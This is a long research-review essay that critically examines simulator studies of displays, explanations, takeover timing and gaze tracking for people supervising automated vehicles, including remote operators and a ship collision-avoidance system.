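Wang, Yan and colleagues, in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), tested several displays on 48 drivers who supervised a car on a loop through a simulated town. Each driver met six silent failures, in stretches of driving of about five minutes. Three failures involved a hazard in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three involved a hazard that was hidden behind something at first. Half of the drivers supervised the car by day and half at night.

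The researchers drove the route themselves in the CARLA simulator instead of using a trained agent, then played back a recording with graphics that imitated an augmented-reality head-up display. They counted a takeover when a participant turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. The simulation then paused and, if the takeover had come in time, skipped the rest of the event. Participants therefore had to decide when to intervene but never had to steer around the pedestrian.

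Four groups of 12 drivers each saw a different display. The first group saw the road without added graphics. The second saw coloured, labelled boxes around the objects the car had supposedly detected. The third saw the planned path as a green line reaching three to five seconds ahead, with shading to indicate the safety margin. The fourth saw both the boxes and the path.

In one event, a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked car. A driver with the path can see the green line run straight through the pedestrian. Noticing the problem takes more work for a driver with boxes, who has to find the pedestrian first and then realise that the box is missing. Until the pedestrian steps out, neither display looks unusual, because there is nobody to put a box around and a good planner might also drive straight past a parked car.

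Wang and colleagues created the failures by removing the expected box, drawing the path through the hazard, or doing both. A missing box was therefore a reliable sign of failure. Boxes from a real detector can flicker or appear late, so a supervisor would have to learn which missing boxes indicate a failure.

Boxes around detected objects also can't reveal every kind of failure. A learned agent may detect a cyclist and still pass too closely. The display would show a box around the cyclist, but the supervisor would need to see the agent's planned path to anticipate the problem.

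### Awareness, trust and takeovers

In questionnaires after each event, drivers rated their situation awareness on a scale with a maximum of 7. Those with boxes rated it 0.61 points higher than those with no display and 0.45 points higher than those with both boxes and the path. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display may have overloaded people, but they didn't collect workload ratings that could confirm this.

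Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust 15.5 points higher than drivers with no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes rated it 20.8 points higher. Ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Boxes alone did not raise trust significantly.

Drivers took over in time in 85.5% of the events, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. The surroundings had a much larger effect. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible than when something had hidden it.

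Higher self-rated awareness was associated with more successful and earlier takeovers, but each extra point corresponded to only about 0.16 seconds more before the collision. If the 0.61 points that the boxes added had the same effect, drivers would gain about a tenth of a second, or 1.3 metres at 50 km/h.

Some of the successful takeovers might have ended in a collision on a real road. Drivers took over with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. A car at 50 km/h covers about 15 metres in that time, barely enough to stop under hard braking. Because the simulation paused at the first firm touch of the wheel or brake, Wang and colleagues could not measure what would have happened next.

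They classed takeovers outside the events as errors but don't report how often each group made them. The success rates therefore can't show whether a display also led to needless takeovers.

The night-driving results also need care because drivers rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night, but the paper's discussion describes it as higher and infers a "night-time vigilance effect" from it. Drivers were more likely to tense their muscles in preparation at night, which does suggest some extra alertness, but they took over later and less successfully.

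### The indirect effect

A display might improve takeovers indirectly, by making drivers more aware. Wang and colleagues examined this possibility with a path analysis, a statistical method that has nothing to do with paths on the road. It estimates how much a display changes awareness, *a*, and how strongly awareness goes with success among drivers who have the same display, *b*. The indirect effect is the product:

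indirect effect = a × b

For boxes, this is 0.840 × 0.512, or about 0.43. The direct effect is any remaining difference between drivers who have the display and drivers who don't, when their awareness is equal. These are the estimates for takeover success, each compared with no display:

| Display | Effect on awareness | Indirect effect on success | Direct effect on success | Indirect plus direct |
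|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.840 | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.638 | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.409 | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

The effects on success use the model's own scale, so 0.431 does not mean 43 percentage points. All three indirect effects were significant, but no direct effect was. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays improved takeovers mainly by raising awareness.

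This conclusion is more plausible for boxes than for the planned path. For the planned path, the negative direct effect cancels the positive indirect effect. The direct estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about −1.0 to 0.3), so it doesn't show that the planned path did harm. But the combined effect gives no reason to think that drivers took over more successfully with the planned path than without it. The path analysis also found that all three displays raised awareness, whereas the pairwise comparisons found a significant increase over no display only for boxes.

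A bigger problem is that drivers rated their awareness after each event, so taking over in time may have raised their ratings, rather than awareness helping them take over. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. A test like SAGAT, with questions before the failure, would have avoided this.

Recordings of the drivers' brain activity offer some independent support for the ratings. Drivers who reported higher awareness tended to have weaker alpha waves near the back of the head, a pattern that other researchers associate with visual attention. But the statistical model of these waves explained only about 5% of their variation, so the recordings can't show how aware an individual driver was.

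The experiment was too small to settle whether displays affect takeovers. The researchers calculated that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. They also report takeover outcomes for only 218 events, although 48 drivers with six failures each should have produced 288. The lack of a significant direct effect is therefore weak evidence that the displays made no difference. The indirect effect is a good reason to run a larger experiment that measures awareness before the outcome.

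### Whether a path should raise trust during a failure

Drivers gave every trust rating in this experiment after a silent failure. Those who saw the car's planned path had just watched it lead into something, yet they trusted the car more than drivers who saw no path. This seems at first to be the opposite of what a supervisor's display should do.

On a more favourable interpretation, drivers may have been rating the car and its display together, and a car that shows a bad plan is easier to supervise than one that doesn't. Before each failure, they had also seen several minutes of sensible driving in which the displayed path matched what the car did, so trusting the display could be reasonable even if trusting the planner was not.

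Wang and colleagues' questionnaires can't separate these two kinds of trust. They also didn't measure trust after stretches without a failure, so they can't show whether the path made drivers better at distinguishing good driving from bad. Since the path did not clearly improve takeovers, the higher trust is not evidence of a benefit. It could become dangerous on a long drive if drivers who trusted the car more began to look away. This experiment provides no evidence that they did, because the drivers knew that failures were coming and had nothing else to do.

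*Is my AV crashing?* (Swain, Kaye and Rakotonirainy, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from an online experiment. 394 drivers in Australia saw photographs of traffic with the car's planned path drawn on the road. The path was green if the car would accelerate or keep its speed, yellow if it would coast and red if it would brake. Participants had to say whether a human needed to intervene. They rated their trust in the car at 5.5 out of 7 when the path was safe and 2.2 when it was unsafe, so their trust depended on the plan they saw.

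They also answered correctly 87% of the time. This shows that people can read such a path, but not that they need one, because every photograph included a path. The researchers had taught participants to answer "yes" when the path was unsafe. Answers to the unsafe scenes took an average of 4.8 seconds, including the time to move the cursor and click, and a supervisor may have less time than that.

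Half of the conditions also included boxes around recognised objects, and these made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or trust. Boxes did help in the simulator, but there Wang and colleagues removed the box from a hazard that the car had missed. Swain and colleagues changed only the path, so the boxes gave no clue to the failure. A supervisor can't know in advance whether the next failure will come from perception or planning, which is a reason to show both if designers can avoid the clutter.

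*Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving* proposes a more demanding display that prompts the driver to approve the car's planned manoeuvres, which is meant to keep the driver involved during long periods of monitoring. Counting the bad plans each driver approved would also give researchers a better test of trust than a questionnaire.

### Earlier tests of projected paths

Wang and colleagues based their path display partly on earlier simulator experiments. They report that Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) found better takeover responses to silent failures when drivers could see the path, in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*. *Walking the Line*, an earlier abstract from Jung's research group, describes the design of such a test. Participants monitored an automated car, with or without its planned route projected on the road ahead, and the car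 could crash without requesting a takeover.

Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Toyota employees used the company's driving simulator. One group saw three markers showing where the car would be within its lane in one, two and three seconds. The other saw an arrow only when the planned path changed. Both graphics appeared on a head-up display above a small picture of the car, not on the road itself. The automation drove well for about 20 minutes, steering around one object, and then failed to detect another in its way.

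Of the 21 people who had the constant markers, 19 avoided the object, compared with 13 of the 23 who had the occasional arrow. People with the markers put their hands on the wheel 4.0 seconds before the collision would have happened and began to steer at 3.1 seconds. People with the arrow did so at 2.2 and 2.0 seconds.

This experiment is stronger evidence for a trajectory display than the photographs or the six-failure experiment. People had to avoid a collision, and they met a single failure after a long period of good driving, which is closer to what a real supervisor faces. But it compared two displays with each other, so it can't show how either compares with no display. The arrow may even have misled people if they learned to wait for it as a sign that the car had detected an obstacle.

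The type of hazard may explain why the path helped in the expressway experiment but had no clear effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment. An object lying on an expressway is visible for several seconds, and drivers had already seen the markers curve around a similar one, so they had time to notice when the markers stayed straight. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car gives the driver much less time to compare the path with the road. Wang and colleagues' drivers also succeeded so often that a display had less room to improve their performance.

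The design of the graphics may matter as well as their content. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) compared three styles of head-up display with 18 young drivers in simulated driving scenes. Drivers took over more slowly with a detailed moving picture of the surrounding traffic than with graphics placed on the road itself. Zhou and colleagues call this difference significant, but the p-value was 0.09, so it could easily be due to chance. With only 18 drivers, the result is mainly a reason to test the effect again.

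### Explanations that made drivers faster but less steady

A display can also help a driver prepare for a takeover request. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, used coloured light inside the car to show how uncertain the automation was. The light changed from green to yellow in difficult conditions and to red in very difficult ones. Some drivers also saw a short written explanation while the light was red, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". The 54 participants were mostly students with an average of two years' driving experience. The paper does not indicate that a trained agent was driving the simulated car.

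In one event, the car drove into fog and slowed down. As the fog thickened, the light turned yellow and then red, and the explanation appeared for drivers who were given one. The car, travelling at about 40 km/h, then detected a stopped vehicle 33 metres ahead and issued a takeover request, which left the driver three seconds to steer around the vehicle or stop.

Drivers with explanations responded significantly faster to takeover requests, and some took over before the request. They also kept a longer minimum time to collision (the least time the car ever had before it would hit something if nothing changed). But their lane position varied more, and they rated the automation as less acceptable and less useful. The explanations had no significant effect on how hard drivers braked, their trust or their workload. Making the light flash or pulse raised workload and had no significant effect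 on any of the takeover measures.

Huang and colleagues suggest that greater awareness of risk left drivers with less attention for steering. But the measure may partly reflect the manoeuvre itself. Steering around a stopped vehicle requires moving sideways, and a driver who does so early and decisively may vary more in position than one who mostly brakes. Without the drivers' paths, it is hard to tell careless steering from successful avoidance.

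The experiment also can't show that drivers benefited from understanding why the car was uncertain. The text appeared before the takeover request, so it was an extra warning, and "Be ready" might have worked just as well as "Dense fog area". A group shown text that gave no reason would have tested this.

The evidence for worse steering is also weak (p = 0.047). The analysis appears to treat 84 takeovers from 54 drivers as if each came from a different driver, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The evidence for faster responses is stronger (p = 0.007) but has the same problem.

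Drivers may have disliked the explanations because they already knew from the red light that something was wrong. As with the highway agents, people's ratings of a display were a poor measure of how well it worked.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Reaction time alone can rank a dangerous takeover above a safer one. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h requests a takeover seven seconds, or about 195 metres, before it would reach a crashed vehicle. One driver brakes as hard as possible within a second, without noticing the lorry close behind. Another takes 2.5 seconds to check the mirrors and then changes lane smoothly. The second driver still has about 125 metres left when starting to steer, more than twice the distance the car would need to stop under hard braking.

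In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) studied what makes takeovers fast and what makes them good. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over from the automation nine times, in traffic of different densities and while doing memory tasks of different difficulty. Each time, they had to change lane to avoid a collision scene ahead and then return control to the automation. The researchers analysed 466 takeovers after excluding some incomplete or invalid attempts.

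They measured reaction times, the car's movements and the drivers' own opinions of how the takeover had gone. They also used questionnaires and eye movements to estimate situation awareness and *spare capacity*, which is the difference between what a driver can do and what the task demands:

spare capacity = task capability − task demand

For example, a driver who rates their capability at 5 and the demand at 3 has a spare capacity of 2. If heavier traffic raises the demand to 5, the spare capacity falls to 0, even though the driver knows just as much about the road as before.

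Liang and colleagues then trained a statistical model, made of many small decision trees, to predict each measure of performance. They first gave it facts about the drivers, such as age and experience, then added awareness or spare capacity to see how the predictions changed. Higher awareness was associated with faster responses, particularly reflexive ones. Spare capacity had a greater overall influence than awareness on takeover quality, including the driver's satisfaction and the car's path.

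This suggests a trade-off for designers of visual explanations. A display might help drivers notice a hazard and react sooner, but reading it could leave them less capacity to check the mirrors and steer well. Huang and colleagues' results would fit this account, although their drivers with explanations did not report a higher workload. Liang and colleagues didn't test any explanatory displays, and the predictors of performance in their model aren't necessarily causes. Drivers also rated their awareness and capacity after each takeover, so a good takeover may have made them feel more capable.

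Other tasks can use up the same capacity. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, drivers had to correct a car that stopped keeping to its lane without alerting them. They reacted more slowly when they were also listening for particular letters in a spoken sequence. The listening task took some of their attention, though it didn't block their view of the road.

Reacting quickly matters more when less time is left. A driver with seven seconds' notice can spend one of them looking around. The drivers in Wang and colleagues' study took over with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare, so almost any gain in time would have helped them. A display for silent failures should therefore prioritize early detection, but researchers should still measure what drivers do next, because a driver who notices a pedestrian in time may still swerve into oncoming traffic.

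### Adapting the request to the driver

A car might vary where and when it requests a takeover, depending on how busy the driver is. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies of how such a system should behave. The simulated car followed set routes, with no trained agent in control. Participants did other tasks, such as searching for a shape or typing the name of a city, until the car requested a takeover.

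The first study compared warnings on a head-up display with warnings on a tablet beside the steering wheel. Its 29 participants had seven seconds to press a button and steer around a hazard such as a crash or road works. They missed 15 takeover requests on the tablet and 3 on the head-up display.

| Average result | Head-up display | Tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, excluding missed requests | 2.59 seconds | 2.78 seconds |
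| Match with an ideal path around the hazard, where 1 is perfect | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Reaction times for answered requests were similar with the two displays. The most important difference is that drivers missed more requests when the warning appeared on the tablet. When Gomaa and colleagues counted each missed request as seven seconds, the gap grew to about 0.6 seconds in favor of the head-up display and became significant. Drivers also steered significantly better after seeing the warning on the head-up display. Takeovers were probably both faster and better with it because drivers didn't have to look up from the tablet before they could see the road.

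In the second study, 37 people received 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice before the car stopped driving itself. There was no hazard ahead, and some participants used the extra time to delay taking over. Self-rated workload varied significantly with the amount of notice, but measurements of brain activity and gaze did not. A driver who sees a countdown and no danger has little reason to hurry, so these results are weak evidence of how much notice people need in an emergency.

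Gomaa and colleagues use both studies to propose rules for adapting the takeover request. For example, a car could give more notice and use the head-up display when the surroundings are complex and there is no immediate hazard. They tested only fixed settings, so no participant drove with a system that followed these rules. Drivers might be confused if a warning appeared in different places on different days.

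One of the rules is also hard to reconcile with the results. Gomaa and colleagues recommend a head-down display, such as the tablet, for hazardous events in simple surroundings. But in the first study, where every event was hazardous, the head-up display shortened reaction times significantly only in the simpler surroundings.

The evidence for adapting to the individual driver is stronger. When Gomaa and colleagues divided the 29 participants into two groups by how they looked around, one group of 15 accounted for 14 of the 18 missed requests. These drivers tended to look at the road for shorter periods and at their other task for longer, and 12 of their missed requests were on the tablet. A car that tracked its driver's eyes might be able to identify such people before they had to take over.

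## Eye-tracking and timing studies

An eye tracker can record whether a supervisor looked at a display in the seconds before a takeover and whether they looked back at the road in time. Researchers have used these recordings to compare ways of presenting an explanation. Other experiments vary when the explanation appears, because a driver needs time to read it before the car reaches the hazard.

### What gaze measures mean

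When people look at a road scene, their gaze rests on one spot (a *fixation*), usually for a fraction of a second, and then jumps to another (a *saccade*). Researchers mark out areas of interest, such as a warning icon or the road ahead, and record the fixations in each. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) defines *time to first fixation* as the time from when something appears until the person's gaze settles on it. *Dwell time* is the total time the gaze spends in an area.

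Suppose a driver first looks at a warning 0.5 seconds after it appears, looks for 0.2 seconds, checks the road and then looks at the warning again for 0.6 seconds. The time to first fixation is 0.5 seconds, the average fixation is 0.4 seconds and the dwell time is 0.8 seconds. A longer dwell time on the warning leaves less time to watch the road.

*Gaze dispersion* is how widely the eyes range, usually measured as the standard deviation of horizontal or vertical gaze position. A driver who keeps checking the mirrors has higher dispersion than one who stares at one spot. *Supporting Car-Following Behavior through V2V-Based Beyond-Visual-Range Information Display* (2025) tested several displays of traffic information. The video version attracted the most gaze, but none of the displays significantly changed gaze dispersion. This is mildly reassuring, although dispersion doesn't show which parts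 of the scene people looked at less to watch the video.

People may look at something for a long time because it interests them or because it is hard to understand, and researchers don't agree on how to tell which. In *Steering through Time* (2026), people's fixations became shorter when they held a conversation during simulated road events, which the study treats as a sign of mental demand. Other researchers treat long fixations as a sign of difficulty. *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study of how automated vehicles communicate with people around them, found no correlation between the total time people looked at the vehicle and how well they thought they understood it. People who looked longer reported slightly lower mental demand. A display that lengthens fixations could therefore be helping or confusing people, and researchers need another measure, such as questions about the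 scene, to find out which.

Where people would look without a display also matters. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2021) compared manual driving with automated trials that replayed either the driver's own steering or a standard recording. Gaze patterns were very similar in manual and automated driving, and people continued to watch points along the car's future path. A trajectory overlay on the road would appear roughly where they already look, while a dashboard would require them to look away.

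A graphic in the right place can still draw attention to the wrong thing. Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, cite an earlier experiment in which some drivers kept looking at graphics on an augmented-reality head-up display during an emergency instead of at the hazard.

### Showing a warning, a reason and a path

Chen and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of a takeover request affects where people look. Their request had three parts: a warning to take over, a reason such as "Vehicle breakdown ahead", and a line showing the path the driver should follow. Because the line advised the driver, it was not quite the same as an overlay of the agent's plan. The researchers designed the graphics themselves and added them to prerecorded videos. They don't report that a trained agent was driving.

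Twenty-four drivers took part. Three were excluded because the eye tracker had captured less than 75% of their data, leaving 21 participants aged 20 to 30. Each watched eight videos on a monitor and did not have to steer or brake. In each video, the car requested a takeover seven seconds before it would reach a broken-down vehicle or road works.

In half of the videos the graphics stayed still. In the other half the icon pulsed twice a second, the text changed colour and the path line appeared to flow forwards. The researchers also varied the timing, showing either all three parts at once or the warning first, the reason after 1.5 seconds and the path after 3 seconds.

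Showing the information in steps instead of all at once reduced the average fixation on it from 0.27 to 0.21 seconds, and the number of fixations from 6.5 to 3.2. Multiplying these averages gives a rough dwell time of 1.7 seconds for all at once and 0.7 seconds for steps, so people may have had about an extra second to look elsewhere. Animation lengthened fixations slightly, from 0.22 to 0.25 seconds, but did not significantly change their number.

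The other gaze measures depended on the combination of animation and timing:

| Average | Still, all at once | Still, step by step | Animated, all at once | Animated, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first fixation, seconds | 1.48 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Length of eye jumps, pixels | 206 | 122 | 158 | 163 |
| Self-rated understanding of the car's intentions, 1 to 7 | 4.99 | 5.47 | 5.22 | 5.25 |

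The still, step-by-step version did best overall. People looked at it soonest, made the shortest eye jumps and reported the best understanding. Step-by-step versions also averaged 78 out of 100 for usability, compared with 70 for the others, but acceptance ratings did not differ significantly.

The drawback is that a driver who looks up from a phone has to wait 1.5 seconds for the reason and 3 seconds, or 43% of the available time, for the path. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 42 metres before the path appeared. A driver who has already seen the broken-down vehicle doesn't need to wait, but also has less need for the explanation.

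Some of the apparent benefit may come from how the researchers measured gaze. The step-by-step versions showed less information in their first three seconds, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the fall in fixations. The area they measured was also smaller at first, which left less room for long eye movements.

The faster first look is harder to dismiss. When the graphics were still, people took more than a second longer to look at the all-at-once version, even though its larger area should have been easier for their eyes to land on. But it is puzzling that, when the warning appeared alone, people took three times as long to look at a pulsing icon as at a still one, since movement usually attracts attention. The result needs to be repeated before designers rely on it.

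The understanding score was also partly a rating of the timing, because one of its three questions was whether the order of the information matched how the participant thought. That question probably favoured the step-by-step version. Participants did not have to say what the car would do or why.

The most important omission for a supervisor's display is the path line, which the researchers left out of the area where they measured gaze. The experiment therefore can't show whether people looked at the line or whether it drew their eyes to the lane they needed to enter. It also had no condition without an explanation, so it compares ways of presenting one but can't show that any of them improves a takeover.

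### Gaze before a takeover

If gaze shows that a driver isn't ready, a car could give more notice or a simpler display. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in a simulator. Their 42 participants watched videos and answered questions, or read news and sent messages, while the simulated car drove at 100 km/h. The car then gave them five seconds' notice to take over, either on an empty stretch of road or before an exit. The paper does not describe the automation as a learned agent.

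Wan and colleagues combined three eye-tracking measurements from the five seconds before the takeover request into a score between 0 and 1. Longer saccades raised the score. Larger pupils and longer fixations, which they interpreted as signs of workload and difficulty, lowered it. Drivers with higher scores tended to press the takeover button sooner.

Wan and colleagues analysed only 108 of the 168 trials, from 27 of the 42 participants. They say they excluded the rest for data-quality problems, such as incomplete eye-tracking data or abnormal responses, and not for how well people took over. Even so, a monitoring system that can't track the eyes of a third of drivers would need another way to judge whether they were ready to take over.

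A statistical model that used the gaze score along with the driver's age, gender, experience and circumstances predicted the correct category of reaction time in 82% of the test trials, or 18 of 22. With so few trials, a few different ones could have changed the figure noticeably. The researchers divided the trials at random, although most or all of the drivers contributed several. The model had therefore probably been trained on other trials from many of the drivers in the test set, and it might do worse with new drivers.

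The gaze score contributed most to the model's predictions, at 29%, but it is not a measure of situation awareness. Wan and colleagues weighted its three eye measurements according to how they varied and overlapped, without checking the weights against what drivers knew about the road. The drivers were also occupied with a video or a phone, so a long fixation could mean that they were reading. The association doesn't show that changing a driver's gaze would make them react faster.

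The study measured reaction time only until the driver pressed a button, so it can't show whether the takeover was safe. Similar caution applies to Gomaa and colleagues' two gaze groups, whose average reaction times differed by 0.22 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres. Such differences could help identify drivers who need an earlier takeover request, but neither study tested whether giving earlier requests based on gaze helps.

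### Directing the driver's gaze

*Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring, 2025) proposes a system to direct the driver's gaze towards hazards that the car detects but cannot identify. A camera inside the car would track the driver's gaze, while software would make a saliency map of the scene and adjust it to favour things relevant to the hazard. A head-up display would then show a series of markers leading from where the driver is looking to the hazard, with sounds added in urgent cases.

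This saliency map marks what the driver should look at, whereas an explanatory map marks what influenced the driving agent's decision. The agent might have ignored a pedestrian highlighted for the driver. If both maps appeared in the same car, a supervisor could easily mistake the safety warning for evidence that the agent had taken the pedestrian into account.

The markers would also direct the driver's gaze to other important objects before the main hazard. This might prevent a driver from swerving away from one danger into another, but looking at two such objects for about a quarter of a second each would delay seeing the main hazard by half a second, or 7 metres of travel at 50 km/h. In an emergency, a marker directly on the hazard might work better.

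Shleibik and colleagues did not build a working prototype or test the idea on people. The proposal also depends on the car detecting that something is wrong. It could help with an unfamiliar object in the road, but not with a pedestrian the perception system has missed altogether.

### Explaining before or after an action

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) compared explanations given before and after a car acted. The 32 participants took four drives in a simulator, with the automation following programmed events. The car spoke its explanations, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." It spoke seven seconds before acting on one drive and within one second after acting on another. A third drive had no explanations. On the fourth, the car gave an explanation and then, seven seconds later, asked for permission to act.

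People rated their trust significantly higher when the car explained its action beforehand than when it explained it afterwards or not at all. They also preferred that car to the one that gave no explanation. When Du and colleagues averaged the drives with explanations before and after the action, trust was not significantly higher than without explanations, so timing seems to have mattered more than having an explanation.

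People did not trust the car more when it asked permission than when it gave an explanation in advance. They also rated the car as less intelligent when it asked permission, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between the four drives.

The comparison used different events for the explanations given beforehand and those given afterwards, a weakness because some of the difference in trust may have come from how alarming the events were. For example, the car explained beforehand that it was slowing for an oversized vehicle, but when a truck stopped abruptly, it explained afterwards that it had changed lane because of an obstruction.

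Nobody took control, because the researchers had instructed participants not to. The experiment is good evidence that passengers like advance notice, but it can't show that a supervisor would catch more mistakes. In an earlier experiment that Du and colleagues review, people drove most safely when the car explained both what it was doing and why, and least safely when it explained only what it was doing. That is a reason to test a path overlay that also shows the cause, such as the detected obstacle, although the earlier experiment used messages rather than a path drawn on the road.

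*Optimal Explanation Generation Using Attention Distribution Model* (Bairy and Fränzle, 2023) describes an experiment in which an explanation given 14 seconds after a takeover request improved drivers' understanding of the request. The explanation came too late to help with that takeover, but it might prepare drivers for the next one. Developers could therefore use explanations after an event to build a supervisor's mental model, and save live explanations for decisions the supervisor can still change.

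### How much notice people need

Bairy and Fränzle also tried to calculate the best moment for an explanation. They consider a car that slows down for something that could be a cyclist or a deer. If it explains too early, it doesn't yet know which. If it waits too long, its passenger may have begun searching the road for the cause. Their calculation uses a model of attention originally developed for pilots:

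P(A) = S − Ef + Ex · V

The probability that a person pays attention to something, P(A), rises with how noticeable it is (S) and falls with the effort of looking at it (Ef). It also rises with how strongly the person expects new information (Ex), multiplied by how useful that information is (V). In the example, expectation grows while the passenger waits, so the passenger becomes more likely to start searching.

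The software assigned mental workload values to searching, waiting and listening to an explanation, then found the timing with the lowest expected workload. When the event was five to nine seconds away, the best time to explain was three seconds before it. When it was ten or more seconds away, the best plan was a partial explanation early on and a complete one three seconds before the event. Bairy and Fränzle acknowledge that the workload values were educated guesses, so the three-second figure was calculated from those guesses rather than from observations of people.

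In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) followed this with a computer game that measured how quickly people could act on a very simple instruction. The 17 participants averaged 45 years old and played on a laptop. In a preliminary task, they pressed the arrow key assigned to a named colour. Average reaction times ranged from 1.2 seconds for the up arrow to 3.16 seconds for the down arrow.

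In the main game, they moved between three lanes to collect coins of a particular colour. A word such as "Red" appeared for two seconds, and they then had nine seconds to collect matching coins before the next instruction. On average, they took 2.58 seconds to act on the word. A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, covers

13.9 × 2.58 ≈ 36 metres

in that time. The distance doesn't include braking.

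People need time to use even one word, but the 2.58-second result is not a general reaction time for drivers. Coins appeared at random, so participants may have spent some of that time waiting for one of the right colour. They also had to remember the instruction while avoiding other coins. A driver who sees a planned path run into a pedestrian might react faster, while one who has to interpret several reward bars would probably need longer.

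Bairy and colleagues argue that the result supports the three-second recommendation. The two numbers are close, but the earlier calculation estimated when an explanation would cause the least workload, while the game measured how long people took to respond. The game never varied how early an instruction appeared before an event, so it couldn't identify the best timing. An average is also a risky basis for a deadline, because some people take longer.

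These times leave little room for a staged explanation. In Chen and colleagues' step-by-step display, the recommended path appeared with four seconds left. A driver who waited for it and then needed 2.58 seconds to act would have only 1.4 seconds left. Drivers in the silent-failure experiment took over with even less time to spare on average, so an explanation they had to read at that point would have come too late.

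Giving earlier notice is also harder for a learned agent than for a scripted car. Du and colleagues' car could announce a slowdown seven seconds ahead because the researchers had programmed the slowdown in advance. An agent that chooses a new action several times a second may not have chosen to brake that early. An early explanation would have to rely on a forecast, as some trajectory overlays do, and might describe a manoeuvre that never happens.

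A car can't time an explanation to a failure it hasn't detected. For these silent failures, a path that is always visible has an advantage over one that appears only before important decisions, because the supervisor can compare it with the road at any moment. But people may stop looking at it, or keep looking at it when they should be watching the traffic. These experiments were too short to measure either problem properly. Chen and colleagues' sessions took 15 to 20 minutes, including breaks.

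### Supervising vehicles from a distance

Remote operators learn almost everything about the road from screens, so display layout should matter even more to them. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, recorded the gaze of 23 people who helped simulated vehicles through road works. Each person handled one to four vehicles at once. They drew a path with the mouse, placed points for the vehicle to follow, or chose from paths the software suggested.

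Whichever method people used, they looked mainly at the large view of the vehicle they were helping. When several vehicles needed help, people spent more than a quarter of their viewing time on a smaller panel showing a second vehicle. They gave very little attention to the list of waiting requests. Workload was lowest and vehicles spent the least time waiting for help when people chose a suggested path. People missed the most requests when they drew a path.

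The study by Colley and colleagues is some evidence that showing an operator possible paths can make the job easier. But it changed how people gave instructions, not how the vehicle explained its decisions. The suggested paths saved work because people could click on them, so an overlay that an operator can only look at might not have the same benefit. The vehicles had also asked for help, so the operators didn't need to notice a failure the vehicle hadn't reported.

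Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, studied a display closer to a dashboard, which showed remote operators the probability that a vehicle would need help. They report that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions. Unnecessary interventions deserve more attention as an outcome because an operator who keeps stopping vehicles that are driving well can cause delays and new hazards. This measure would be most useful alongside a count of the necessary interventions that operators missed.

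Remote supervisors' ratings of their own awareness can be a strange measure of what they know. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to monitor simulated cars and drones using camera views, a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of approaching vehicles, or both. Participants rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest alone, when the screens were off, than with the camera views alone. For cars, the average SART scores were 23.7 with the vest and 21.3 with the camera views.

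The vest gave people the directions they had to report, so they may well have felt better informed. It could also leave a supervisor's eyes free for the road. But someone whose screens are blank can't see whether an approaching object is a lorry or a cyclist, or judge whether the agent's plan makes sense. The experiment did not track gaze, and nobody had to intervene.

None of these remote-operator studies compares a trajectory overlay, a saliency map and a dashboard. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) comes somewhat closer, with static and dynamic versions of an operator's screen, but its 36 online participants rated usability and did not supervise moving vehicles. Experiments also tend to use alert volunteers, but in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (2025), a study of operators on board real shuttles, 27% of work shifts followed less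 than six hours of sleep.

The closest comparable study of explanations involves ships. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) asked four experienced officers to supervise a simulated vessel with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The system used an optimisation program, not an RL agent. It gave each possible route penalties for collision risk, breaking navigation rules, changing course and other factors, then chose the route with the lowest total.

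The officers saw the proposed route, the original route and an alternative on a map. A short text beside the map explained why the system ranked its proposal above each of the other two. The software generated this text by finding the criterion on which the proposal had the greatest advantage and expressing it in familiar terms, such as how close two ships would come. It also simulated the voyage to find the next avoidance manoeuvre, so that officers could read the explanation before the ship turned.

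This keeps the text short, but it leaves out the proposal's disadvantages. In the earlier example of an agent behind a parked van, changing lanes scored 5 points higher on progress than braking but 2 points lower on safety. An explanation produced this way would include the gain in progress and omit the loss in safety. A supervisor deciding whether to intervene needs to know both.

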